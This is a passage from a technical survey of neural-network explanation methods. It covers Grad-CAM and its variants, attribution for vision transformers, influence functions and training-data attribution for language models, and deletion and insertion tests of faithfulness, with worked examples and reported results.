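Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network in which this error is easy to measure. They took a version of VGG16, a standard image classifier, and permanently set to zero the weights connecting the lower part of the last feature maps to the rest of the network, so the bottom 54 of 224 rows of pixels could not affect the output. The network had the correct label among its top five guesses for 87.0% of test images, against 90.4% without the restriction. They tested it on 100 spliced photographs, each with one animal in the unusable strip and another of the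 same kind above it. The strip's part of the Grad-CAM map had 22.7% of the norm of the whole map (the square root of the sum of its squared scores). A uniform map would have had 49%.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, drop the averaging and multiply each activation by its own gradient:

$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k.$$

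This is gradient times input, applied to an inner layer instead of the pixels. It gives $[2, -2]$ and $[2, 0]$ in the two examples above.

If one fully connected layer turns the last feature maps directly into logits, each cell of the HiResCAM map is guaranteed to equal what that position adds to the logit. This is because the logit is then a sum of weights times activations plus a constant, and the gradients are the weights. If the network averages its feature maps first, as a ResNet does, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer give the same map up to a constant factor, and the guarantee covers both. Draelos and Carin's proof does not cover networks with several fully connected layers, or maps computed at earlier layers.

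The guarantee also concerns cells of a feature map, not regions of the image. In the restricted VGG network, HiResCAM highlighted nothing in the unusable strip, but its enlarged map was blank over 61% of the image when only 24% was unusable. Each cell depends on a much wider area of pixels than it covers in the heatmap. The five usable rows of cells cover the top 80 rows of pixels but depend on pixels as far down as row 170.

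People tend to prefer Grad-CAM's map even though it is the less faithful one. Draelos and Carin removed the averaging step from a ResNet and showed crowd workers both kinds of map for 250 pairs of image and class, without saying which was which. For 18 of the 20 classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map better focused on the labelled object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, at 31.8% against 29.1% (the shared area divided by the combined area). Draelos and Carin suspect that Grad-CAM's averaging spreads the map beyond the locations the network used, which happens to cover more of the object. A developer who chose between the methods by their agreement with human masks would therefore choose Grad-CAM, the wrong method for finding shortcuts.

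### Other variants

Most other methods in the family change the weights but still give each feature map a single weight. The last column of the table shows Taimeskhanov and colleagues' results on the spliced photographs.

| Method | Weight of a feature map | Norm in the unusable strip |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average positive gradient, rescaled using second and third derivatives | 28.8% |
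| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting cells with high activations more | 23.8% |
| Score-CAM | Output after masking the image with the feature map | 19.9% |
| Ablation-CAM | Relative drop in the output after setting the feature map to zero | 21.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the activations, whatever the class | 51.7% |
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient for every cell | 0.0% |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure real changes in the output but still fail this test, because a single weight per feature map cannot separate the cells that matter from those that do not. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes that the methods also have different goals. Grad-CAM is designed to find feature maps that locally support the score, and Score-CAM to find masks that preserve it. *CASE* (2025) reports that many activation-based methods also produce nearly identical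 maps for different classes.

In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) place Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at two ends of a scale. They arrange the gradients in a matrix $G$ with one row per cell and one column per feature map. Grad-CAM replaces every row with the average row, and HiResCAM keeps $G$ as it is. Their method keeps only the few strongest patterns in $G$, which they find by singular value decomposition. On brain scans, its median concentration on the tumour was 2.19 times that of a uniform map, compared with 2.02 for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM. But even the five strongest patterns held only 63–69% of the squared gradient. The method localises tumours better but discards much of the information about how the output responds, so its advantage is in plausibility.

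### Layer, resolution and negative evidence

Grad-CAM requires a choice of layer, and the same prediction gets different maps at different layers. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, where filters respond to features such as object parts and the grid still records position. In their examples, the maps located the object progressively worse at earlier layers, whose filters respond to small local features. This comparison is based on which maps look right, so it doesn't establish that the last layer gives the most faithful map.

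The last layer also has the coarsest grid, 14 by 14 cells in VGG16 and often 7 by 7 or 8 by 8 in newer networks. Enlarging the map makes it smooth without adding detail. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues studied a classifier with an 8-by-8 grid that labelled 97.9% of test brain scans correctly. Pituitary tumours covered 1.41% of the image on average, or 0.9 of a cell. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of cases. Interpolation puts that point at the centre of a cell, so it misses a small tumour that lies between two centres, however good the weights are. They estimate that a target needs to cover about four cells. Adding a 30-by-30 layer raised the hit rate of their own method from 7.3% to 27.7%.

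A metal token that covers 1% of a chest X-ray would occupy half a cell of a 7-by-7 grid. A penalty on that cell would also apply to the part of the patient next to the token.

The ReLU in step 4 removes negative evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative cells probably belong to other classes. Without the ReLU, their error in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. They recover the negative evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients, which in the 2-by-2 example gives 0.5 in the bottom right and zero elsewhere.

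The negative values that the ReLU discards can matter as much as the positive ones for finding shortcuts. In the X-ray collection of Zech and colleagues, pneumonia labels were far rarer on the NIH's films than on Mount Sinai's. A classifier that had learned this would treat an NIH token as evidence against pneumonia. The token's cell in the pneumonia map would be negative, so the ReLU would set it to zero and a penalty on the map would not discourage the shortcut. Penalising the map before the ReLU, or penalising the reversed map as well, would fix this.

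### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each as a list of numbers called a token, and mixes information between tokens through attention. A standard one has an extra class token, from which it computes the logits. Its main layers have no convolutional feature maps, so to apply Grad-CAM, a developer usually drops the class token, arranges the patch tokens in a grid, and treats each token entry, taken across the grid, as a feature map.

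Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, count well over 100 plausible maps for a single standard vision transformer, depending on the layer, the point within the layer, and whether the weights come from the gradients of the patch tokens or of the class token. For one photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, while others highlighted the surroundings or looked almost inverted. Of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers, only 26 justified their adaptation or clearly relied on earlier work that did. In the other papers, readers often cannot tell which map a figure shows, and researchers are free to pick the most convincing one.

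The usual advice to take the last layer can fail completely here, because only the class token goes on to the classifier after the final attention step, so the patch tokens no longer affect the logits. Their gradients are zero, and Wall and colleagues found nearly blank maps when they averaged those gradients. An explanation loss on such a map would be close to zero whatever the model relied on. Wall and colleagues often got more plausible maps from intermediate layers, but they do not claim that any one version is the most faithful.

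### Grad-CAM as a training signal

Despite these problems, Grad-CAM is popular for explanation losses, partly because it takes little compute. It needs one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer, whereas integrated gradients needs a full backward pass for every step along its path. Score-CAM runs the network once for every feature map, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found it roughly eight times slower than the gradient methods. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues trained up to 2.1 times faster with a loss on final-layer attributions than with one on pixel attributions, though they used a different attribution method.

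Grad-CAM is also differentiable almost everywhere, so the loss can train the network directly. This generally takes double backpropagation, but only through the layers above the chosen one. A network that averages its last feature maps doesn't need it, because the weights $\alpha_k^c$ are then the classifier's weights divided by $Z$, and the map is an ordinary output of the forward pass. Draelos and Carin note the same advantage for HiResCAM when one fully connected layer follows the feature maps.

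The coarse grid is a drawback for diagnosis, but it allows training with boxes, which take much less work to draw than object outlines and are about as precise as a map of 49 cells. One loss that Rao and colleagues use is minus the fraction of the positive attribution that falls inside the box. In the 2-by-2 example, that fraction is 1 for a box over the left column and 0 for a box over the right. Another loss compares the map with the box cell by cell, which pushes the map to fill the whole box, including any background in it. Some losses need no boxes. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained Grad-CAM maps of brain scans to move with the image when it was flipped or cropped. The maps overlapped more with tumours without becoming consistently more faithful.

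A box constrains only the location of the signal in the chosen layer. Because each cell in that layer depends on a wide area of pixels, the earlier layers could carry information about a hospital tag from the corner of an X-ray into a cell over the lungs. The Grad-CAM map would then highlight the lungs and satisfy the loss, even though erasing the tag would still change the diagnosis.

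## Influence functions: tracing a prediction to training data

Influence functions score training examples, whereas input gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM score parts of an input. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, mostly for small regression problems. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks.

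### Deriving the formula

Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the training examples, each an input with its label, and let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on example $z$. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss. To estimate the effect of removing $z$ without retraining, give $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$:

$$\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta).$$

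Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $\hat\theta$. Setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ cancels the example's share of the average, which is the same as removing it. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

Now differentiate this condition with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$. The sum changes only because $\theta_\varepsilon$ moves, so it contributes $H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss at $\hat\theta$. The other term contributes $\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives

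$$\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Extra weight on $z$ moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss on $z$. The inverse Hessian makes the movement larger in directions where the average loss is flat, because movement along them raises the loss on the other examples only slightly.

The prediction to explain is called the query, $q$, and its loss changes at the rate $-\nabla_\theta L(q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$ by the chain rule. Koh and Liang use this rate as the score, so their helpful examples have negative scores. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, reverse the sign so that the score describes removal, which is easier to read:

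$$\psi(z, q) = \nabla_\theta L(q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

With this sign convention, a positive score means that removing $z$ should raise the loss on the query by about $\psi/n$, so $z$ supported the model's answer. A negative score means that removing $z$ should lower the loss.

### The mean of three numbers

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and predicts $\theta$ for every input. The training data are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, 3, and its second derivative is 1, so $H = 1$. At $\theta = 3$ the gradient of the loss on 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, which gives $d\theta_\varepsilon/d\varepsilon = 3$. Removing the 6 means $\varepsilon = -\tfrac13$, so the formula predicts a change of $-1$. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is $-1.5$.

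For any weight $\varepsilon$, the exact change in this model's estimate is $\theta_\varepsilon - 3 = 3\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The first-order formula keeps $3\varepsilon$ and drops the denominator, which is the curvature of the reweighted loss. Removing the 6 also removes a third of the curvature, so the estimate moves further than the formula predicts. For a mean of $n$ numbers, the true change is $n/(n-1)$ times the predicted one, which makes it 50% larger with three examples and 0.1% larger with a thousand.

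The query adds another approximation, because the formula replaces a curved loss with a straight line. For $q = 2$, the score of the 6 is $1 \times 1 \times (-3) = -3$, so removing the 6 should lower the loss on the query by 1. The loss actually falls from 0.5 to 0.125, so the formula gets the direction of the change right but overestimates its size.

### Where the formula works

The approximation can be very good when there are many examples and the loss is convex. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, then retrained it without each of the 500 most influential images in turn. The predicted and actual changes in the query's loss matched closely.

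Influence scores can also trace a model's errors to a misleading pattern in its training data. In one experiment, researchers planted such a pattern in data used to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The training set had 20,000 patients, including 24 young children. The researchers removed the records of 20 children who had not returned, which left four children, three of whom had returned. The trained model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficient for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients. But for a misclassified child, the influence scores of the four training children were 30 to 40 times as large as the next highest score.

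### What deep networks break

The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, that training has reached its single minimum, and that the Hessian $H$ has an inverse. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions. A deep network often has more parameters than training examples and many equally good solutions, joined by directions in which the loss is flat. The Hessian then has no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero, at a point where the loss may curve downwards in some directions.

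The usual way to get an invertible matrix is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ and add damping, a small positive multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$. $G$ combines the first derivatives of the network's outputs with the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. For cross-entropy, $G$ has no negative curvature, so $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse.

Koh and Liang tested damping on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged. Predicted and actual changes in loss correlated at 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. However, they retrained the network from its finished parameters rather than from scratch.

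*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports fairly accurate estimates for shallow networks but often erroneous ones for deep and wide networks such as ResNet-50. Accuracy also varied with weight decay and the choice of query. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the cause of these errors still unclear and re-examined how researchers validate the scores. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, analysed five problematic assumptions and concluded that most have workable remedies. The exception is parameter divergence. After training examples are reweighted, the parameters diverge as training continues, so the scores lose predictive power even without randomness in training.

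"Fragile" can also mean unstable under small changes to the query. In the formula for $\psi$, only the query's gradient depends on the query's input. A small change $\delta$ to the input changes that gradient by about $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L \cdot \delta$. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows that, for a simple network, this instability grows with the input's dimension. An invisible change to an X-ray could therefore change which training films rank highest.

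### A different counterfactual

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated the mismatch with retraining into five parts. Most of it came from three differences between the situation the formula describes and retraining from scratch:

- The formula starts from the finished network, while retraining starts from random parameters and may end at a different solution.
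- Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- A network that stopped early would keep changing if training resumed, even with no example removed, and the formula leaves this out.

The remaining two parts, the linear approximation and the inexact solution for $H^{-1}$ times a gradient, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

Bae and colleagues found that the damped formula closely tracks something else, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. If $\theta^s$ are the parameters at which training stopped, this function gives the solution of

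$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2.$$

The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the new prediction on example $i$ is from the old one. When the loss is half the squared error, $D_i$ is half the squared difference between the two predictions. Removing $z$ now means raising the loss on $z$ while keeping the other predictions and the parameters close to what they were. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same damped matrix and interpretation for language models. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the damped formula is the exact influence for this objective.

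In the example with 1, 2 and 6, setting $\lambda = 0$ makes the new objective agree with retraining, and both give 1.5, a change of $-1.5$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ changes the influence estimate from $-1$ to $-0.5$. This damped estimate is close to the exact solution of the new objective, a change of $-0.6$, but far from the effect of removing the example and retraining, which is still $-1.5$.

Which question matters depends on how the answer will be used. Bae and colleagues argue that the new question is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples, and that leaving out the effects of longer training is sensible. But a developer who wants to know whether a classifier would stop using the hospital tag if it had been trained without one hospital's films needs to know the result of retraining without them. Knowing the exact effect of removing each film individually would not be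 enough, because if thousands of films carry the tag, removing any one changes almost nothing, although removing them all might change a great deal.

### Approximating the curvature

Since a deep network's Hessian is too large to build, Koh and Liang solved for $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(q, \hat\theta)$ iteratively, which requires only Hessian-vector products. They could then reuse the solution for every training example. Language models need approximations that take even less compute.

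Gradient similarity sets $H = I$ and compares the gradients of $z$ and $q$ directly. The rationale is that a training step on $z$ moves the parameters against the gradient of $z$, so it lowers the query's loss if the two gradients point in similar directions. TracIn, an earlier method, sums the dot products of these gradients over training. A simpler version uses only the final parameters and often takes the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so that examples with unusually large gradients don't dominate.

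Ignoring curvature can give influence estimates the wrong sign. In Koh and Liang's logistic regression separating the digits 1 and 7, many of the harmful training images had the same label as the query. When they dropped the inverse Hessian from the influence formula, every image with that label appeared helpful and every other image appeared harmful.

K-FAC approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix one layer at a time. In a linear layer, the gradient for one example is the outer product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. If these two vectors are statistically independent, the layer's matrix is a Kronecker product, $A \otimes S$, where $A$ describes the inputs and $S$ the output gradients. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, but $A$ and $S$ together have two million. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of this product and re-estimates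 the curvature along each one, which takes another pass over the data.

TrackStar compresses every gradient with a random projection, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. It then replaces the Hessian with the average outer product of the compressed gradients. It mixes in the same average computed from the query gradients, which reduces the weight of directions that dominate those gradients.

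### Recovering a property that training data taught

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether such methods find the right training examples when the answer is known. They chose a property, such as a grammatical rule, and split the training text into sentences with and without it. They trained one model on all the text and another, from the same initial parameters, only on the sentences without the property. They used GPT-2-type models and training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

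The grammar tests were pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. To pass a test of a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, a model had to rank the right answer first under three different wordings. The researchers kept only queries that the full model got right and the other model got wrong, so that the removed sentences plausibly explained the difference.

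They then ranked a pool of about five million training sentences with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. They left out the extra step in EK-FAC because it barely helped. Each sentence's score was its influence on the correct version of the query minus its influence on the incorrect version. The recovery rate is the share of the top ten sentences that contain the property. For comparison, they also ran BM25, a standard text search method that scores overlapping words and does not use the model.

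| Property | Accuracy, all text | Accuracy, property removed | Recovery, best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions (wh-islands) | 58.7% | 44.5% | At most 51% | About equal |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 86.0% | 54.0% | At most 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
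| Facts, mixed public-domain text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | Lower |

The grammar results and the first row of fact results come from the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, while the Wikipedia model was trained on 4.8 billion. K-FAC recovered the most for all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest, so the curvature correction seems to help.

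Many of the sentences that lacked the property were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. The list also contained many fragments without a finite verb. The researchers attribute these to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a short text more weight.

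BM25 scores perfectly on reflexives without any information about the model, because the paired sentences differ only in the pronoun and a search for that pronoun finds the right ones. A high recovery rate therefore makes an attribution plausible but doesn't prove that the model's answer depended on the recovered sentences. The retrained models provide causal evidence, but only for the removed sentences as a group, not for individual scores. For facts, removal lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, which left only 52 usable facts from the mixed text and 261 from Wikipedia. Each setting also had only one training run, although influence scores vary with the randomness of training.

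### Changing the examples that score highest

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested the predicted effect more directly on four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention, which is when a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They then deleted the highest- or lowest-scoring 2.5% of examples, or doubled their weight, and retrained. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were the opposite of those predicted.

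Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better. The model abstained more when the new responses declined to answer and less when they gave an answer. These changes were substantially larger than those from rewriting random examples. The ranking was therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but it did not reliably predict the effect of reweighting them, which is what the formula estimates.

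Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) had more success with deletion in *Concept Influence*. They fine-tuned language models on data that was half benign and half harmful. Harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the bad behaviour. They got the best results by measuring influence on the activity of a direction inside the network that represents a trait, such as "evil", rather than on the loss for a single query. They argue that a single query favours training examples with similar wording over those with similar meaning. Their results probably differ from Luo and colleagues' partly because half the data was harmful, so a method that roughly separated the halves could remove much of the harmful data.

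The choice of method also changes the ranking. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Rankings agreed moderately among methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients, and little between methods that use different kinds, such as gradients and word overlap. The methods are therefore not interchangeable, though the comparison does not establish which ranking is right.

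### Following the training run

Unrolling methods avoid assuming that training reached a minimum. They follow the recorded sequence of updates and estimate how leaving an example out of one update would have affected all the later ones. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a step of size $\eta_t$ against the gradient, the predicted change in the query's loss after $T$ steps is

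$$\eta_t\, \nabla_\theta L(q, \theta_T)^\top \Bigg[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_s H_s)\Bigg] \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta_t),$$

leaving aside division by the batch size. The gradient on the right is the nudge that $z$ gave the parameters at step $t$. Each factor in the product carries the nudge through one later update, where $H_s$ is the curvature of the loss on that update's batch. In the example with three numbers, $H = 1$, so a step size of 0.1 multiplies the nudge by 0.9 at every step. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of it remains.

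The influence function is a special case of this formula. Suppose training has settled at a minimum, the curvature is constant, and $z$ takes part in every update. Summing the contributions of $z$ then puts the series $\eta\,(I + (I - \eta H) + (I - \eta H)^2 + \dots)$ between the two gradients, and this series equals $H^{-1}$ when the step size $\eta$ is small enough.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that a large part of the error comes from using the wrong update rule. Existing methods assume SGD, but most modern networks train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. The researchers derived a version that follows AdamW and compared both versions with the true effects, which they measured by repeating the training run with one example left out of one update. The table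 gives the rank correlation with the true effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking, at the highest and lowest step size (learning rate) for each model.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Assuming SGD | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | $10^{-3}$ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | $10^{-3}$ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
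| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Accounting for the optimiser actually used in training improves the estimates in every setting, but they still rank examples poorly at high learning rates. The remaining error comes mostly from treating each update as linear. This approximation is worse for larger steps, and its errors accumulate over the rest of the run, so estimates are better for examples used near the end of training. The test leaves an example out only once and keeps the rest of the run the same, which makes it easier than predicting the effect of removing it from training entirely.

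### Influence scores in a training loss

An explanation loss could contain influence scores, for instance to stop films with a hospital tag from supporting the diagnosis of other films with the tag. Training on it requires the derivative of $\psi$ with respect to the parameters. The derivative of the inverse Hessian is

$$\frac{\partial H^{-1}}{\partial \theta_k} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \theta_k}\,H^{-1},$$

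which contains third derivatives of the loss between two inverse Hessians. The Hessian is also an average over the whole training set and changes with every update. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, report that a direct calculation was infeasible on a 12-gigabyte graphics card even for a linear model with 206,000 parameters.

In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) avoided computing the inverse Hessian by replacing it with the identity. They began with a variant of the influence function, $H^{-1}\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$, that describes a change to a training example's pixels instead of its weight. Without the inverse Hessian, and summed over the parameters, this gives one number per pixel, which measures how the summed gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters would change if the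 pixel changed. Their loss multiplies this number by the pixel's input gradient and penalises the squared product wherever a person has marked the pixel as irrelevant. The method therefore penalises input features and no longer assigns scores to training examples.

They tested it on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the label in the training set but was random in the test set. The unguided model got every training image right but did no better than chance on the test images. The new penalty improved test accuracy, which is evidence that the model relied less on the patch. The improvement took fewer passes through the data than with a penalty on input gradients alone. Training took nine minutes instead of seven. The network had only two hidden layers, of ten and five units, so the result is weak evidence about larger networks.

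Because this loss uses a product, the penalty is also zero whenever the input gradient of a marked feature is zero, whatever the other factor is. The hospital tag in the earlier example, which contributes $c(3t^2 - 2t^3)$ to the logit, would therefore incur no penalty, since its slope is zero at both $t = 0$ and $t = 1$.

Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, put influence scores between training examples into the loss. They dropped the inverse Hessian and used the cosine between gradients. In one task, a language model had to tell long texts from short ones, but a marker word at the start of each text matched the label most of the time. For a given long text, other long texts with the same marker had higher influence than long texts with the other marker, by 0.15 on average on a scale from $-1$ to 1. The influence loss is the square of this kind of difference, and training alternates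 between it and the ordinary loss. The method needs no mask, but the developer must know which examples carry which version of the shortcut. In controlled tests on two datasets, it reduced reliance on the shortcut more than adversarial training, which tries to remove the shortcut from the network's internal representation.

A version that needs less computation uses only the final-layer weights for the correct class, which makes the score the cosine between the two texts' internal representations. A model could satisfy this loss without giving up the shortcut. Suppose the representations of two texts with different markers are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, where the second entry encodes the marker. Their cosine is 0, compared with 1 for two texts with the same marker. Adding a constant entry of 10 to every representation raises the cosine to 0.98, so the difference almost disappears, but the final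 layer can still use the marker. Han and Tsvetkov do not report such a solution, but Yadav and colleagues found that training can change influence scores while accuracy changes little.

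## How faithfulness is tested and what the tests find

Feature attribution methods give widely different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two such explanations was below 0.5. To test which explanations are faithful, researchers change the input, the training data or the model and check whether the result fits the explanation, or they build a task in which they know what information the model has to use.

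### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes an image's pixels in order of their attribution scores, highest first, usually by painting them black or grey, and records the trained model's output after each step. If the attribution map is faithful, the output should fall quickly and leave a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a faithful map should give a large area. *RISE* (2018), which also introduced an attribution method of that name, proposed both tests as automatic measures of whether an explanation gives the true cause of a decision. It argued that people cannot judge this by looking at a map.

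Let $x^{(k)}$ be the input after $k$ of its $d$ features are gone. With straight lines between the points, the area under the deletion curve is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{f(x^{(k-1)}) + f(x^{(k)})}{2}.$$

Suppose a linear model computes the pneumonia logit from four features of a chest film:

| Feature | Value | Weight (gradient) | Weight times value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tag | 10 | 1 | 10 |
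| Left lung | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Right lung | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Heart | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Gradient times input ranks the tag first and the heart last, and the plain gradient gives the reverse order. If features are removed by setting them to zero, starting with the highest ranked, the logit falls from 28 to 18, 10, 4 and 0 under gradient times input, and the area under the curve is 11.5. Under the plain gradient, the logit falls from 28 to 24, 18, 10 and 0, and the area is 16.5. A smaller area is better on this test, and no order gives a smaller area than gradient times input.

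Now suppose removing a feature only lowers its value by 1. Each removal then reduces the model's output by the feature's weight. The gradient's curve is 28, 24, 21, 19, 18, with an area of 21.75, and the curve for gradient times input is 28, 27, 25, 22, 18, with an area of 24.25. This time the gradient scores better. Both results are correct, because the model responds differently to losing a feature than to a small change in it.

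Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that for linear models, the choice of fill-in value affects which methods get the best deletion score. When zeros replace the removed pixels, gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and covering parts of the image all achieve the best possible score. When the test adds uniform noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best. They also compared more than 15 methods on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion ranking depended heavily on the fill-in value, so a researcher could choose a value that favours a particular method.

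Tests on text have the same problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing, a method that scores words by zeroing their features, should in theory be unbeatable when the test also zeroes features and measures the change in probability. The paper instead measures how often the prediction flips, which may weaken this advantage.

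*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) compared 11 existing methods on ResNet-50 and ImageNet, and integrated gradients had the best deletion score (0.065) but the worst insertion score (0.154). Grad-CAM scored 0.139 on deletion and 0.563 on insertion. Both tests depend only on the order in which a map ranks the features, not on the size of its attribution scores. A map that gives the tag 90% of the credit does exactly as well as one that gives it 30%, provided both rank the features in the same order.

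### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to these tests is that the network was never trained on half-deleted photographs, so its output may fall either because important evidence is gone or because the black speckles are unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on similarly damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the pictures, but the original network could not use it.

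The problem is worse for insertion, which starts from an image with no content. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the training data, as represented inside the network. Images far outside that data accounted for 80% of the insertion score, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Insertion rankings barely changed with the fill-in value. Picard and colleagues attribute this to the strange starting image, which favours any map that quickly makes the picture look normal again.

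One response is to choose a better fill-in value, such as noise, a blurred copy, or a patch painted in by another model. Picard and colleagues found that the existing choices that removed more information also produced stranger images. For most of the choices, the network confidently predicted some class when given an image made entirely of the fill-in value, so the fill-in itself acted as evidence for a class. They instead generate a fill-in image that leaves the features in the network's second-to-last layer at zero. This improves the trade-off between removing information and keeping images normal, but each network needs its own fill-in image, which would complicate a comparison between a guided and an unguided model.

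### Remove and retrain
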